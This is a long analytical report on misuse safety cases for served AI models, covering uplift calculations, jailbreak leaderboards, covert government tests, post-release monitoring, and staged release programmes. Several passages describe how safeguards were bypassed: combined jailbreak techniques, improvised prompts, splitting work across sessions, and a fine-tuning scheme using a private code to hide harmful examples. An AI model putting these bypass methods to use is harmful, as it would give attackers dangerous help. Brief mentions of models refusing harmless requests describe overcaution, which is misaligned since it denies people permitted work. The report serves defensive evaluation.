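A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't provide dangerous help. In a control case, the developer argues that the safeguards keep attackers from getting dangerous help the model can provide.

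Clymer and colleagues wrote out a control case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the served model doesn't raise the expected harm from some class of misuse above a threshold T. Three claims support it:

- The model could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- The safeguards keep the risk from that route below T.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place.

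Capability tests and expert judgement support the claim about the route. Most of the work goes into the claim that the safeguards are strong enough, which the developer tests as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.
2. Testers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how many they manage in how much time. It grades each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the helpful-only model's.
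3. A different team measures how long it takes to get back in after a ban. The main testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds the time they would have lost. If a tester would have been banned five times and each new account takes two days, the developer adds ten days.
4. The developer combines these results into E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards.
5. An uplift model turns this delay into expected harm, which the developer compares with T.

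The uplift model calculates the yearly harm from a route as:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

In this formula, a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average harm from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. The developer calculates the risk without the model and again with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds.

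Safeguards reduce the risk by making attackers spend longer to reach the same point:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests a novice would make per day to an unprotected model. If Q is five and a project needs 100 requests, they take 20 days on an unprotected model. If getting those requests past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the chance of success that an unprotected model would have given after 20. An attacker who would give up after 40 days would not reach that chance of success.

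Clymer and colleagues assume in their model that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, that the number of attempts stays fixed, and that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose values that overstate the danger. However, a test so cautious that it keeps raising false alarms will burden companies for no benefit. The developer also has to repeat the tests after release and correct any dangerous rise in risk within a month.

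### What the numbers can and can't settle

A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on guesses. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of attack, and 0.1% of them, or one a year, succeed without the model. If an unprotected model raised the success rate to 0.5%, five would succeed, four more than without it. Safeguards that prevented 95% of those four added successes would leave 0.2 a year, or one every five years.

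Whether 0.2 added successes a year is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does. If each success killed 50 people on average, the model would add ten expected deaths a year, and the developer would have to compare that with its threshold.

Nobody can measure most of these inputs directly. The number of attempts is a guess, because people planning an attack don't report it and most of them probably give up unnoticed. The success rate without AI is also a guess, based on very few known cases. Capability tests and trials with beginners help estimate the 0.5%, but the developer still has to extrapolate from laboratory exercises to real attacks. The 95% has the best evidence, since it can come from testers' results, but it holds only if real attackers do no better than the testers.

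| What changes | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 |
| 10,000 attempts instead of 1,000 | 2 |
| Unprotected model raises success to 1% instead of 0.5% | 0.45 |
| Safeguards prevent 80% instead of 95% | 0.8 |
| Every attacker has a universal jailbreak | Up to 4 |

The last row is the most worrying because one person can find a universal jailbreak and post it for everyone else. The safeguards then fail for many attackers at once, so an average taken over separate testers can look reassuring until a jailbreak spreads.

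Preventing 95% of added successes is also much harder than blocking 95% of harmful requests, because an attacker can keep trying after a block. A developer that uses its classifier's block rate in the calculation without adjusting it could therefore greatly overstate the protection.

The arithmetic is useful even with such poor inputs. The developer has to write down its guesses, so a critic can dispute one of them, such as the number of attempts, without rejecting the whole argument. The arithmetic also shows which guesses affect the result most.

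### Serving a model that is past a threshold

A control case can allow a developer to serve a model that has dangerous capabilities, as Anthropic has done. The company has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns help with weapons that already exist, and CB-2 concerns help with new ones. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as past CB-1 but not CB-2, and still serves it. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

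Anthropic's capability tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning help that Anthropic says the user couldn't find anywhere else. Anthropic therefore couldn't argue that the model lacked the dangerous capability, and the release depended on the classifiers.

A developer can serve the same weights with different safeguards for different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and anyone can use it. Organisations that need cybersecurity or biology abilities for defence or medical research can apply for access to Mythos. If Anthropic published the weights, it would in effect give everyone Mythos, because Fable's classifiers run on the company's computers.

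Anthropic can also change its thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more. But an outsider judging whether the safeguards are strong enough needs to see evidence about the safeguards themselves, as well as whether the company places a model above or below the threshold.

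### Three tests from outside

FAR.AI, the research group that had early access to Inkling, compared four served models in July 2026 in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The group assembled known jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an expert. It tried these on harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. Only combinations that did well on a small sample were tried on all 360 requests. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject.

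With FAR.AI's tools, finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000. Grok 4.5 was more resistant in biology, where the expert's combinations produced no universal jailbreaks for it, though they had produced ten for Grok 4.3.

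After 1,000 random combinations without a success, up to about 0.3% of all combinations might still work. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so some 300,000 working ones could remain. The automated grading also missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks when checked against human judgement, but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failures. At those rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short of the bar.

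The grading didn't cover whether the answers were accurate, and jailbreaks can make a model less competent. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on the science test GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so a developer shouldn't count the loss as a safeguard.

FAR.AI also proposed that developers should, at minimum, use the best reasonable safeguards already in use elsewhere, so that none of these known or easily found jailbreaks reliably gets dangerous help. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) warns that meeting this minimum does not make a model secure. The minimum is hard to object to, since other companies already run the necessary defences. But it leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which can be the most effective against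 well-protected models.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, had people test safeguards instead of running a fixed set of attacks. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November. They gave two platforms a scenario about a bombing with mass casualties and the other two a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards triggered on all four, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. In under 12 hours, each platform produced information that GAO judged viable for an attack, based on research, surveillance and interviews with experts. The information wasn't new, but the platforms combined it into plans within hours, while a person might have needed weeks or months.

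*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the investigators posed as ordinary users with limited knowledge of AI. GAO didn't reveal which platform produced each result, so readers can't use the tests to rank the companies. One platform suggested a target date when no event was taking place, and GAO couldn't safely verify every step. One company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended. The investigators also bought upgraded accounts on some services. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for registered, paying customers in the United States. If paying makes an account look less risky, an attacker can gain that advantage by buying an upgrade.

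Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a broader measure, the Safety Index, in *Toward a safer future* (December 2026). It consists of five evaluations, one of which tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias.

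### Why the verdicts differ

Claude and ChatGPT failed GAO's tests, while the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held in FAR.AI's tests a few months later. Both results can be correct, because the tests defined failure differently.

| Test | Who or what attacked | What counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | A fixed set of 1,500 attacks | One attack that works on at least 75% of harmful requests in a subject | Two of four models failed |
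| GAO | Investigators who adapted as they went | Information someone could probably use to carry out an attack | All four platforms failed |
| Artificial Analysis | Sets of requests, some with common adversarial techniques | Answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones | A score for each model |

A provider that measures only individual responses can completely miss a safeguard failure when an attack takes several answers. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from GAO's tests and told GAO that three fell short of its current policy expectations, as Brinsa reports. By that count, more than 99% were acceptable. But GAO looked at what the investigators had by the end of the conversations, which was a viable plan.

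GAO's investigators could also change their approach after a refusal. Their prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms, and they succeeded only when they improvised. FAR.AI ruled out such adaptation because it would have cost too much to repeat across so many attacks and requests.

The subjects and dates differed too. Anthropic's published classifiers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a plan to damage the grid with a drone or firearms, as in two of GAO's tests, may have fallen outside their scope. GAO tested in the spring, and the companies say their products have changed since then. Fable 5 came out in June, so GAO's result for Claude probably applies to an earlier model.

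The Safety Index can differ from both because it counts refusals of harmless requests. A developer that blocked nearly all biology, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 at launch, would score well on a test made up only of harmful requests but could lose points on the index for refusing harmless ones. Artificial Analysis also tests closed models through their makers' own services and open-weight models without any classifiers, which fairly reflects what a motivated attacker would face in each case. But a company that plans to run an open-weight model behind its own filters would need to test that combination itself.

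Average attack success rates can also confuse, because the same rate matters more for some harms than for others. In a test by the technology company Cisco, attacks on 15 models succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time, according to The Next Web. Even 8% could be serious if one good answer is enough to cause harm, but it might matter much less for a project that needs dozens of reliable answers.

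A developer should therefore choose tests that fit the requirement it wrote at the start. The effort needed to find a universal jailbreak is a sensible measure for a biological weapon, which a novice might need months of detailed help to build, but a poor one for an attack that someone could plan in an afternoon from public information. For that kind of attack, the developer needs tests like GAO's, and it should compare the result with what the same person could have done using a search engine. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few answers are enough to cause serious harm.

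## What can be monitored after release, and what follows when a safeguard fails?

Tests before release cover one version of a model, one set of safeguards and the attacks that the testers knew about. All of these change once people start using the model. A developer that offers the model through an API can keep measuring how well its safeguards work and repair them when they fail, but one that has published the weights can do little of either.

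### Why test results become outdated

Clymer and colleagues point out that far more people look for weaknesses in a model after release than before it. Most of them mean no harm, but one may post a universal jailbreak that an attacker can copy. The provider may also add tools, admit new kinds of customers or update the model. OpenAI has said that it can improve models more often than it used to, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it has built automated tests to keep up with these changes.

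People also adapt to safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case that began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers had added a fallback that used a competitor's model when Claude refused a request. They later wrote a test that failed if a request of that kind reached Claude at all. Anthropic doesn't say that the researchers intended harm. Testers could hardly have anticipated this platform before release, because its developers built parts of it in response to the safeguards.

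### Estimating the misuse that nobody catches

A provider can count the misuse it catches, but a higher count may mean more misuse or better detection. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The accounts provide evidence of attackers' techniques, but their number doesn't measure how many attackers the company missed.

To estimate the missed share, testers can open ordinary accounts and behave like attackers without warning the monitoring staff. Suppose the monitors catch 45 of 60 planted misuse projects, or 75%, and 30 real ones in the same period. If they catch real attackers at the same rate, there were about 40 real projects and they missed about ten. Real attackers may well be more careful than the testers, in which case the monitors missed more.

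Staff can also review a random sample of conversations that no safeguard flagged. This finds common kinds of misuse, such as spam, but is poor at finding rare ones. If reviewers find nothing in 3,000 exchanges, up to about 0.1% of exchanges could still be harmful, by the same rule of three that applies to failed capability tests. For a provider handling 10 million exchanges a day, that is up to about 10,000 harmful ones. A provider looking for a handful of would-be bomb makers would do better to concentrate its reviews on riskier subjects and accounts.

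A third estimate uses the overlap between independent sources. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as its sources of leads. Suppose a provider's own tools find 40 harmful operations and its partners separately report 20, of which 10 are already on the provider's list. The tools found half of what the partners found, so they may have found half of everything:

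estimated total = (40 × 20) / 10 = 80

Together the two sources include 50 operations, which leaves about 30 that nobody has found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The method assumes that the sources are independent, but both probably find clumsy attackers more easily than skilled ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

An absence of cases is hard to interpret with any of these methods. Anthropic's misuse report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and its only case involving a Fable or Mythos model was one of illicit distillation, in which a company secretly trains its own model on another's outputs. But Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed. The report also gives some direct evidence that the stronger safeguards worked. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, tried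 to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu in mammals did all of the work on two of Anthropic's weakest models because classifiers blocked it on the stronger ones. Misuse of one model can therefore fall partly because users move to another, so a provider should track all its models together.

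### False alarms and returning users

Appeals give a rough indication of false alarms. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans for the first half of 2026. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals.

About 3.5% of banned users appealed in each period, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3.3% to 10.6%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as the number of bans grew almost eightfold, or it may have judged appeals more generously. The share of bans that were mistaken could be well above the 0.4% that Anthropic reversed in 2026, since many people who lose an account unfairly won't appeal. To measure that share, reviewers would have to recheck a random sample of all bans. The ban totals include every kind of violation, such as using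 Claude from an unsupported country, so 11.4 million is not a count of dangerous users.

Banned users can return under new accounts, so the number of bans also doesn't show how many people lost access. The operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days of the bans in May, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. A provider learns more from the share of banned operators who return and how long they take, though it can only count the returns it recognises. Developers should use these figures to update the safety case. A developer that had assumed a ban would delay an attacker by a month would have to redo its calculation after seeing one return in days.

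Some attackers use stolen API keys instead of their own accounts. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so anyone who steals one can use the model as that customer. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media entirely on stolen keys, and an extortion group used a single stolen key for about three weeks. Identity checks don't prevent this, because the provider checked the customer whose key was stolen, so the provider has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed.

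### What a bug bounty can measure

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report weaknesses. For a model served through an API, a bounty can test the safeguards continuously. Clymer and colleagues recommend this, and also recommend letting the testers search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. The developer in their hypothetical example also buys jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. The price is a useful measurement because safeguards offer little protection if anyone can defeat them for $50.

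The number of reported weaknesses means little unless the developer also reports how hard people looked for them. Anthropic reported the number of attempts when it compared its two classifier designs. Without that figure, the fall from 13 serious weaknesses to 2 would have looked like a much larger improvement than it was. If a bounty programme receives few reports in a month, the reason may only be that the best participants have lost interest or can sell their discoveries for more elsewhere.

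The developer also needs to know how long each weakness could be exploited. That requires three dates: when the bypass first worked, when the developer learned of it and when the fix took effect. The first date is the hardest to establish, but staff can search stored conversations for earlier uses of the same technique. Anthropic's transparency page gives figures for bans, appeals and reports of child abuse material, but not for the time it takes to fix a jailbreak. That figure would be very useful to outsiders, because the harm from a bypass depends heavily on how long it lasts.

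### What a slow fix costs

In the invented safety case example used earlier, an unprotected model would add four successful attacks a year, and the safeguards would cut that to 0.2.

Now suppose somebody posts a bypass that lets half of all attempts through to the unprotected model. While it works, those attempts produce added successes at a rate of two a year:

added successes = 4 × 0.5 × (days open / 365)

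| Days until the bypass is closed | Added successes through the bypass |
|---|---|
| 14 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 0.16 |
| 90 | 0.49 |
| 180 | 0.99 |

About a twentieth of these would have happened anyway, because the safeguards were already letting 5% through. A fix within 14 days keeps the harm well below the 0.2 that the safeguards let through in a normal year. The harm from the bypass reaches that level after 37 days and about five times that level after 180 days.

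The formula treats harm as immediate, which suits an attack that someone can plan in an afternoon. A fix can still interrupt a project that takes months. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeated all the safeguards on a served model. With their example settings, three months passed before the risk crossed the developer's threshold, so the one month they allowed for a response was enough. But they assumed that news of the jailbreak wouldn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. They also leave open how a developer should handle harms that take only a few days, when any realistic fix might come too late.

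If the developer had published the weights instead, it could not close the bypass in existing copies. Downloaders could remove every safeguard, and the model would add four successful attacks a year for as long as people used it and nothing else made the attack harder. That number would be lower if attackers already had an equally capable open-weight model.

### Deciding the response in advance

A developer should decide before release what result would force it to act, because commercial pressure may tempt it to explain away a bad result later. Suppose the company in the example will accept at most 0.5 added successes a year. Normal leakage accounts for 0.2, and the remaining 0.3 allows bypasses of this severity to stay open for a total of about 55 days a year. The company could therefore tolerate three 14-day bypasses, but a fourth would exceed the limit.

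The plan should also specify who decides and what they will do. The mildest step is to retrain a classifier on the new attack. If that fails, the provider can block a whole subject, limit it to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer start responding when its forecast of the risk approaches the threshold, before the actual risk crosses it, and suggest rehearsing the response before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes monitoring after release, tests of the model, and outside research among the sources for its risk assessments.

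Some providers make monitoring a condition of access. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six Fable and Mythos models for which the company keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without this storage for internal applications, but Anthropic may withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. OpenAI likewise reserves the right, in its developer documentation, to require data storage for particular models. Storage is one of these models' safe operating parameters, as this report uses the term, and a customer who can't accept it may have to use a weaker model.

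### Harmful work in harmless-looking parts

A monitor that checks one conversation at a time can miss a harmful project even if it classifies every conversation correctly. Anthropic reported that a group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. The safeguards blocked many requests but let others through. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, before Anthropic banned its accounts.

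Sometimes the evidence of harm lies outside the conversations. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. Its instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Only someone who knew that the studio advertised its service as fully human could tell that it was a fraud. Investigators often need such outside information. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an inquiry that started with AI-generated social media posts and led to a supposed think tank whose website carried copied academic work.

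Stored data lets a provider connect related requests. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have military or other harmful uses. Anthropic could see who was working on what, but not why. It concludes that classifiers alone can't separate good from bad uses of advanced biology, and that providers also need to know who their users are. A 30-day window also captures very little from someone who asks one useful question every few weeks.

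### Customers whose data the provider doesn't keep

Many businesses buy access with zero data retention, where the provider deletes each prompt and answer after processing the request. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company's existing safety systems for these customers assess each interaction separately, so they can't follow a project split across several interactions. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content, and its users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention terms after the bans.

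Anthropic responded by requiring 30-day storage when it released Fable 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the requirement overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Many regulated companies found it hard to accept, so Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposed a compromise, due to reach customers in phases from autumn 2026. The customer can keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warnings to the customer's staff for review.

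OpenAI is testing a similar system called Private Safety Processing, which also relies on storage that the customer controls. The system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Anthropic's arrangement should work well against a thief with a stolen key or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to stop them too. It is much weaker when the customer is complicit. For example, a reseller that profits from misuse could ignore the warnings. Classifiers that act during a conversation still apply to these customers, but stopping misuse spread over several conversations depends largely on how carefully Anthropic chooses who may use the system. The temporary zero-retention option also leaves a gap, since Anthropic argues that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful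 period.

### Monitoring a fine-tuning API

A provider that offers fine-tuning has to monitor the training as well as the conversations. It can screen the examples a customer uploads, run safety tests on the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it, and keep running its usual classifiers once the model is in use. The tests matter even when the customer is honest, because harmless training data can accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

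A determined customer could get past all of these checks by first using innocent text to teach the model a private code, then uploading harmful examples written in that code. A filter couldn't read the examples. The altered model might still refuse dangerous requests in plain English, so it would pass the safety tests, and the later conversations would also be in code. The provider could treat unreadable text as suspicious, but some customers have legitimate reasons to train on unusual formats.

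A developer might also offer fine-tuning for a while to see what people do with a model before publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues argue that the developer would usually not restrict the training data during this period, so malicious users would have little reason to disguise theirs. That may be true of casual misuse, but someone planning a serious attack would probably wait for the weights, whose use nobody monitors.

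### What remains visible after the weights are public

In early 2024, OpenAI worked with Microsoft to cut off hackers linked to several states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI (2024) told the NTIA that this would have been impossible with open weights, because the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells access to its models, but a case in Anthropic's 2026 report supports it. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to write software for targeting air defences. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts, but it could not cut off a separate model that the researcher ran on an internal network.

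With open weights, the developer and outside researchers depend on indirect evidence:

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Download counts | Which models are popular and whether interest is growing | Who runs the model, how often and for what; copies from other sites |
| Altered versions on hosting sites | What changes people make and share, including removed refusals | Versions that people keep to themselves |
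| Provenance and forensic methods | Which original model an altered one came from | What anyone used it for |
| Hosting companies' checks | Uploads that openly break the site's rules | Harmful abilities that only show up in testing |
| Incident reports | Harm that somebody noticed and connected to a model | Failed or unnoticed attempts, and often which model was involved |

Altered versions of a model are probably the most informative thing to monitor after its weights are released. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Hosting companies can remove such models but struggle to find them all. Testing every upload is expensive, especially if the test includes fine-tuning.

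Provenance methods are meant to establish where a model came from. A developer can put a watermark into the weights, either by training the model to respond in an unusual way to a secret prompt or by adding a faint pattern directly to the weights. An investigator who finds a suspicious model can look for the mark. But fine-tuning the model, compressing it or merging it with another can make current watermarks undetectable, and people do all of these for ordinary reasons. Marks that depend on how the software chooses each word are even weaker, because a user can switch them off.

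Heritage inference statistically compares the weights of two models to test whether one descends from the other, and it needs no watermark. Comparing one pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole hosting site would take millions of comparisons, since even 3,000 models form about 4.5 million pairs. The methods also work less well on models that have several parents and on models trained on another model's outputs.

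A third technique, proof of training, would let a developer prove cryptographically how it had trained a model, for instance that it had left out certain data. That could help a company check a model before using it. The technique currently requires far too much computation for large models, and the proof would not cover what happened to the model after training. Casper and colleagues found no mention of any provenance method in the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025.

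If these sources reveal serious misuse, the developer can replace the model, ask sites to delist it and warn the likely targets. OpenAI's 2024 comment suggests giving operators of critical infrastructure access to a model before its wide release, so that they can improve their defences. It also mentions measures unrelated to AI, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These preparations take time, and once the weights are public, attackers can get the model as soon as defenders can.

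## What can limited and staged access add?

A developer can give defenders a head start by widening access to a model gradually, a practice known as staged release. OpenAI used the term in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model whose weights it published in four sizes over nine months. The forum post *Staged release* quotes OpenAI's timetable: 124 million weights in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI looked for problems between releases. In May it published sample outputs from all four sizes, so that others could train people and software to recognise machine-written text. Developers later kept the weights of many leading models private, and the term came to cover almost any way of opening an API gradually, such as admitting a few customers first or leaving out fine-tuning.

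### Six stages of access

Developers now use or propose six main stages:

| Stage | What the developer can learn | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | What the model finds in real systems, and how fast people can fix it | A rogue employee or a thief misuses a model that has few safeguards |
| Verified users | Which legitimate work the safeguards block | More accounts to steal, and applicants who lie about their purpose |
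| Public API | How attackers phrase requests and get round refusals | Anyone can find a jailbreak and share it |
| Fine-tuning API | What people train the model to do | Customers train refusals away or add harmful skills |
| White-box access for researchers | How easily the protections inside the model come off | The weights leak |
| Open weights | Only what people publish or report | Anyone can alter the model, and nobody can withdraw it |

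The order of the access stages can vary. A developer might give a few researchers white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter a model's weights and activations, before it opens a public API. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are only because they could study open weights directly. White-box access allows such work without publishing the weights, but they can leak if researchers hold copies, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA model.

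Casper and colleagues describe some technical options between an API and open weights. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's, so the developer can still cut the user off. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and researchers don't yet know how much harder that gets as models grow. The two computers also have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down. Alternatively, a developer could publish an encrypted model but remain the only one able to encrypt its inputs. That currently works only for models with tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 has.

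### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it judged better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and it decided not to offer the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company instead gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for the partners to find and fix flaws before attackers had a model as good. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

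Mythos Preview had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

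Fixing the flaws was much slower, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical, and confirmed that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. Anthropic publishes running totals for findings of all severities. The security site Openwall (2026) recorded the May figures, and the November ones come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by its other models:

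| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent out about 21 reports a day and maintainers patched about three. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if the reports stopped. The real backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic's count misses some patches, and more than half of the reports went out without outside review and may include false alarms. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Companies can move faster on their own code. In three weeks, customers of a security tool running on the public model Claude Opus 4.7 patched more than 2,100 flaws.

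Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The complaint about trust is fair, since outsiders can't check the figure of 10,000. But he gives no evidence for his claim about Mythos. Mozilla's result is evidence against it, as is AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks.

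Publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, so there is also good reason to withhold details. By convention, researchers wait 90 days before publishing. Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't changed the record. VulnCheck examined that record and found 18 flaws that already had patches when Anthropic reported them. Partners at first had to keep their findings confidential, but Anthropic later let them publish, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

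### From 50 partners to the public in nine weeks

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

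One week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers, and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It now considered the safeguards strong enough for public release. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours attacking them in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

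Little of this evidence came from Glasswing. The partners were trusted organisations using a model for defence, so they had no reason to attack the classifiers that the public version would depend on. Anthropic had planned to test new safeguards on an Opus model, where a failure would matter less. That was sensible, but it was a separate programme that could have gone ahead without Glasswing.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit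 code, including Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms in ordinary programming. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the easing of the controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

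Amazon's cloud division had been a Glasswing partner from the first day, but two months with Mythos Preview couldn't have revealed a weakness in classifiers that Anthropic added for the public version.

### OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity models

OpenAI admitted many more people but loosened its safeguards gradually. Under its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026, the company checks who a user is and then relaxes the safeguards for defensive work. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026). It offered the most thoroughly vetted of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less.

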